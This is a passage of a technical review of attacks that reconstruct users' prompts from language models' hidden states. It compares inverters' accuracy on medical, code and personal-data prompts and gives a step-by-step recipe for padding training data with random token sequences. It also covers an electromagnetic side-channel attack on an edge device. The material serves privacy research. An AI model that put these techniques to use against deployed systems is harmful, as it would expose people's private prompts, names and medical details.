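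The inverter also produced outputs much longer than its usual training texts. The longest prompt in a sample of 479 Instruction-2M prompts that Dong and colleagues used elsewhere had 63 tokens. To reach an F1 of 73 on a 177-token SyntheticGPT prompt, the inverter would have had to recover about 57% of the tokens, or roughly 100, even if its entire output was correct.

On NoRobots, the inverter's errors were spread unevenly across texts. It recovered 13% of the texts exactly, but evenly spread errors at this F1 would leave practically no exact matches, as the first section noted. With evenly spread errors, recovering 13% of texts exactly at the average length of 89 tokens would require a token accuracy of 97.7%.

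Variation in prompt length can't explain the gap. At 66% accuracy, a five-token prompt would be recovered exactly only about 12% of the time, so a set averaging 89 tokens could reach 13% overall only if a very large share of its prompts were that short. The difference between F1 and token accuracy doesn't explain it either, because token accuracy can't exceed F1 when the output has the right length.

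The accuracy must therefore vary a great deal from text to text. The average F1 is 66 and the exact matches have an F1 of 100, so the other texts average about 61. A more gradual split would also fit. If the inverter had 99% token accuracy on about a third of the prompts, it would recover 41% of those exactly, or 13% of the whole set, and the other two-thirds would have an average F1 of about 50. About one in eight prompts has no privacy protection, which is easy to miss from the average F1 alone.

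On SyntheticGPT, every recovered text contained errors, even though the average F1 was higher. To recover a few complete prompts, an attacker would have done better with NoRobots, but to learn the general meaning of every prompt, SyntheticGPT would have been better.

### Medical questions and code

For longer texts, Dong and colleagues trained T5 on 9,485 NoRobots prompts of up to 3,384 tokens. They tested it on the 100 longest prompts from each of two datasets, a set of mental-health questions and a set of programming problems called Evolcode. Neither subject was a focus of the training data. With states from Llama-3-8B, the inverter did well on the mental-health questions but, by their account, could not produce meaningful text for the programming problems. Training for ten passes through the data instead of three helped more on the mental-health questions, where F1 reached about 89, than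 on the programming problems.

Most of the trained inverter's difficulty with code must come from what it had learned, because the hidden states clearly contained enough information about programming prompts. Dong and colleagues' white-box search, which uses no training texts, recovered these prompts only slightly less well than medical ones. With its best settings, it reached an F1 of 92.1 and 94.5 on two programming sets, compared with 97.9 and 96.7 on two medical sets.

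Chen and colleagues' GRU, which was trained on news, had a similar weakness. Changing the topic within ordinary English harmed both inverters far less than switching from English to code. Questions about mental health use mostly the same words and grammar as other questions, so subject matter may not be what makes code difficult.

### The limit on training length

Dong and colleagues also varied the maximum length of the training texts, and the table gives the resulting token F1. In the 8B columns, the inverter was trained on hidden states from Llama-3.1-8B and tested on those from the closely related Llama-3-8B. Dong and colleagues report similar results when training and testing used the same model. The 70B columns are for Llama-3.3-70B.

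| Maximum training length | Mental health, 8B | Programming, 8B | Mental health, 70B | Programming, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 54 | 28 | – | – |
| 256 | 79 | 41 | 56 | 29 |
| 512 | 63 | 31 | 91 | 60 |
| 1,024 | – | – | 89 | 56 |

For each target, the best limit was the same on both kinds of text. A low limit may teach the inverter to stop too soon, but it's less clear why a high limit should hurt, since it only adds material. If the training prompts were about as long as the NoRobots test prompts, most were under 256 tokens, so raising the limit changed only a minority of the examples.

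Some of the differences may come from stopping training too early. Dong and colleagues noticed that the 8B inverter began to generate prompts only in its third pass, which was the last pass in the comparison of limits. Longer texts may take more training to learn. They continued to ten passes only with the 256-token limit, so the 512-token limit might have done as well with more training. The comparison is useful for choosing a limit for a short training run, but it doesn't establish that long training texts are harmful.

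The 70B results also support a less negative conclusion about code. With a 512-token limit, F1 on programming problems was 60, and the similarity in meaning was 94. An attacker could learn what a problem was about from the reconstructed text, even though it was far from a faithful copy.

### Tokens that never occur in training

Some errors on unfamiliar texts occur simply because the training texts never contained the right token. A classifier trained from scratch will almost never predict such a token, because its target probability is always zero and every training step pushes its score down.

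Luo and colleagues ran into this problem with their per-position classifier, which they trained on Wikipedia text. It recovered 98% of the tokens in other Wikipedia text from GPT-2's hidden states after layer 32, but only 61% of those in the questions of SQuAD2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset. They attribute the drop to the roughly 25% of SQuAD2.0's tokens that were absent from the training data.

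Missing tokens can't account for the whole drop. If they made up 25% of the running text, a classifier that was still 98% accurate on the rest would score about 74%, so another 12 points or so were lost on tokens it had seen. Luo and colleagues' notation suggests that the 25% counts distinct vocabulary items. Rare items are the most likely to be absent, so missing tokens would then probably make up less than 25% of the text and account for even less of the drop.

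The obvious remedy is to find or write sentences that contain the missing tokens. Luo and colleagues tried asking GPT-4o for a ten-token sentence with "test" as the third token, but it put the word in the wrong place, as in "He studied hard for the upcoming test". It may also split a word into different tokens from those of the target model. They therefore gave up on meaningful sentences and did the following for each missing token:

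1. Draw a random sequence of tokens that do occur in the training texts.
2. Cut it off at a random position and put the missing token at the end.
3. Run the result through the target model and add the labelled states to the training set.
4. Repeat until the missing token has 256 such sequences.

They randomized both the position and the preceding tokens because each affects the hidden state differently. Moving "which" around in a text changed the shape of its cluster in their two-dimensional plots. When they kept it at position 100 and varied the preceding tokens 200 times, the states varied mainly in directions that the plots did not show. Training on only one kind of variation would not train the classifier to handle the other.

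Luo and colleagues report that, with the added sequences, accuracy on the new datasets rose from as low as 50% to over 90%, with a typical gain of about 20 points. On prompts with names, dates and other personal details, however, accuracy ranged from 92% to 98% after the first layer of their four target models and from 81% to 86% after the last.

The classifier also did better on SQuAD2.0 than on Midjourney prompts, even though the added sequences covered the missing tokens of both. Luo and colleagues relate this to the total variation distance between token frequencies,

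½ · Σ |p(v) − q(v)|,

where p(v) and q(v) are the frequencies of token v in the two datasets and the sum runs over the vocabulary. It is 0 for identical frequencies and 1 when the datasets share no tokens. The distance from the Wikipedia text was 0.50 for SQuAD2.0 and 0.73 for the Midjourney prompts. Two datasets are too few to establish a relationship, but the order is what one would expect if the classifier learned a prior over tokens.

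The procedure also treats rare tokens oddly. A token that never occurs in the Wikipedia text gets 256 examples, while one that occurs there once gets only that one. Luo and colleagues estimate that a good classifier needs about 200 examples per token, so adding examples for rare tokens would make sense too, but it would require more queries. The added sequences already raise the total for Phi-3.5 from 2.4 million tokens to 73 million, and the estimated cost from $6 to $183 at the GPT-4o price that Luo and colleagues used.

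### Why nonsense works for a classifier

Luo and colleagues model a hidden state as a large part that depends on the token plus a small shift caused by the tokens before it. The classifier receives only this state, so it doesn't learn which words tend to follow which. Its training examples only need to cover the shifts that real sentences cause, and random sequences can do this even though they are meaningless. In Luo and colleagues' plots, the synthetic states for "one" and "which" covered the real ones at several depths.

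In the low-budget attack from the previous section, however, where the attacker sends the whole vocabulary in random order, the synthetic states resembled real ones in early layers but grew less similar in later layers. Late states largely serve to predict the next token, and a model's predictions after random tokens are unlikely to resemble its predictions after a sentence.

An autoregressive decoder would learn more from these sequences than the builder intends, because it conditions on the preceding words as well as the states. Luo and colleagues tested only the classifier, so what follows is a prediction. If the decoder has a state for every token, random sequences might be good training, since the preceding words don't help predict the next one and the decoder can lower its loss only by reading the states. But it could learn to read the states only after nonsense, and still rely on likely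 wording after ordinary prose. It would then still miss a rare surname in a normal sentence. Replacing one word of an ordinary sentence with the missing token would probably work better, because the decoder would learn that an unexpected token can follow normal text.

With only one state, the decoder would have to reconstruct the entire random sequence from a single vector. Published one-state inverters already have difficulty reconstructing ordinary sentences, where the wording provides clues, so most of the training effort could go into reconstructing random sequences, which the inverter never has to do in use.

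A pretrained decoder has an advantage. T5 learned to use most of its vocabulary from ordinary text before it was trained on hidden states, so it has already encountered words that are missing from the inversion data. But a decoder can't output a character that its vocabulary can't express, however much inversion data it is trained on. In one of Dong and colleagues' examples, T5 recovered the opening of a request for a database query, then filled the table that followed with its marker for unknown symbols. They attribute this to the training data, which did not cover such tables. The vocabulary may also be a cause, because T5 has no token for some characters common in code, such as curly brackets.

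Training the inverter to predict a vector instead of a label is another way to let it recover tokens absent from its training data. In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026) recorded the electromagnetic signal from a Raspberry Pi 5, a single-board computer, while it ran Llama-3.2-1B. They trained a network to estimate the model's final hidden state from the signal, then used the model's public output matrix to turn the estimate into a score for each token in the vocabulary. The training signals covered 50 words, mostly about health and privacy.

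For these 50 words, the network's first choice was right 94.3% of the time. For other words, the right token had a median rank of 1,327 among 128,256. Subtracting the average hidden state from the training targets improved the median rank to 443. The first choice was still never right, but the errors became more sensible, with "doctor" and "patient" near the top for "clinic". A further change to the training objective brought the median rank to 54. An ordinary classifier for the same 50 words had to assign every new word to one of them, often with high confidence when the new word was medical. This experiment recovers words from a signal rather than a hidden state, but the problem of unseen tokens is the same.

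### One state from an unfamiliar text

*Rep2Text* tested its Wikipedia-trained adapter on 100 clinical notes that GPT-4.1-mini had written. The notes had at most 16 tokens each and contained details such as patients' names, dates, symptoms and treatments. About 13% of them scored above the average for Wikipedia passages. About half of Wikipedia passages would score above that average if their scores are spread roughly evenly around it.

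The results varied widely. The inverter recovered "A. Rogers, 71, admitted for pneumonia, stable vitals." word for word, but for "Pt denies pain, tolerating diet." it only repeated "2.5 kg". For a note about Karen J., aged 41, with recurrent migraine, it wrote the address of a medical website followed by "Kaplan, M., 41, migraine recurrent". The address seems to come from the prior. The inverter had detected a medical subject and started the way medical text probably starts in the data it or its decoder was trained on.

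The test changes the form of the text as well as its subject. The adapter had trained only on passages of exactly 16 tokens, most of which stop mid-sentence, while the notes are complete and often shorter. *Rep2Text* also let the decoder write 24 tokens, to leave room for introductory text such as the website address. Given "Diabetic foot ulcer dressed daily.", the inverter produced the whole note more than once, as items in a numbered list, but ROUGE-1 was only 0.53 because every repeated word lowers precision. The low scores therefore reflect both failures to recover the text from the state and failures to stop, and failures to recover the text matter much more for privacy.

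Alhalawani and colleagues also built an inverter that recovers a prompt from a single hidden state. It expands the 2,048-entry state into 48 pseudo-tokens for T5-Base. They collected 2,688,674 prompts from public sets of instructions, questions, conversations and specialist texts, and trained on about 95% of them. The rest can be used to test the inverter on new prompts from the same sources. They also kept all 17 prompt templates from their signal recordings out of the training data, so that the inverter would have to recover phrasing it had never seen.

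They claim to recover the meaning of the prompts, not the exact words, and their measurements suggest why exact wording would be hard to recover. Each template told the model to say a given keyword, and they compared the hidden states just before the model produced it. The average cosine similarity was 0.82 for the same keyword in different templates, 0.71 for different keywords in the same template, and 0.60 when both differed. The state thus depended on the instruction's wording, but more on the keyword. An inverter that can recover the keyword but not the wording has to fill in the wording from its prior.

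Holding out whole templates is a stricter test than holding out random prompts, which may differ from training prompts by only a word or two. Still, all 17 templates make the same unusual request, so success on them would be weak evidence that the inverter could handle, for example, a long medical question. The real attack adds a second mismatch, because the inverter trains on exact states computed in software but receives estimates from the recorded signal.

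### Counting the examples

The sizes of the training sets differ by a factor of almost a thousand if one counts texts:

| Inverter | Training data | States it receives per text |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 8.8 million web passages | All or one |
| Alhalawani and colleagues | About 2.55 million prompts | One |
| *Rep2Text*, adapter only | 640,000 passages of 16 tokens | One |
| Dong and colleagues, long texts | 9,485 prompts | All |
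| Luo and colleagues | 2.4 million tokens | All, one at a time |
| Luo and colleagues, with random sequences | 73 million tokens | All, one at a time |

The number of texts is a misleading measure of training data, however, because an all-states inverter gets a hidden state for every token, while a one-state inverter gets one per text. If the 9,485 prompts averaged 89 tokens, like the NoRobots test set, they supplied about 840,000 states. *Rep2Text* used about 67 times as many texts but got only 640,000 states from them. One-state inversion therefore needs far more texts to get the same number of states, and each state is also harder to decode.

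More data doesn't always make up for the wrong kind of data. Dong and colleagues trained a T5 inverter on Instruction-2M, which has about two million texts, judging by its name, and it had an F1 of 66 on NoRobots prompts. The inverter they trained on fewer than 10,000 NoRobots prompts reached about 89 on long mental-health questions. These scores don't isolate the effect of the training data, because the test texts differ and the second inverter made more passes through its data. But the second inverter trained on texts of up to 256 tokens, while the first probably saw few longer than about 60.

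A large and varied training collection can nevertheless nearly eliminate the shift between training and test text. The all-states inverter of Li and colleagues scored 95 BLEU on fragments about countries, athletes and products that it had never trained on. It had trained on 8.8 million web passages, so few of the words in those fragments can have been new to it, and none of the fragments was long.
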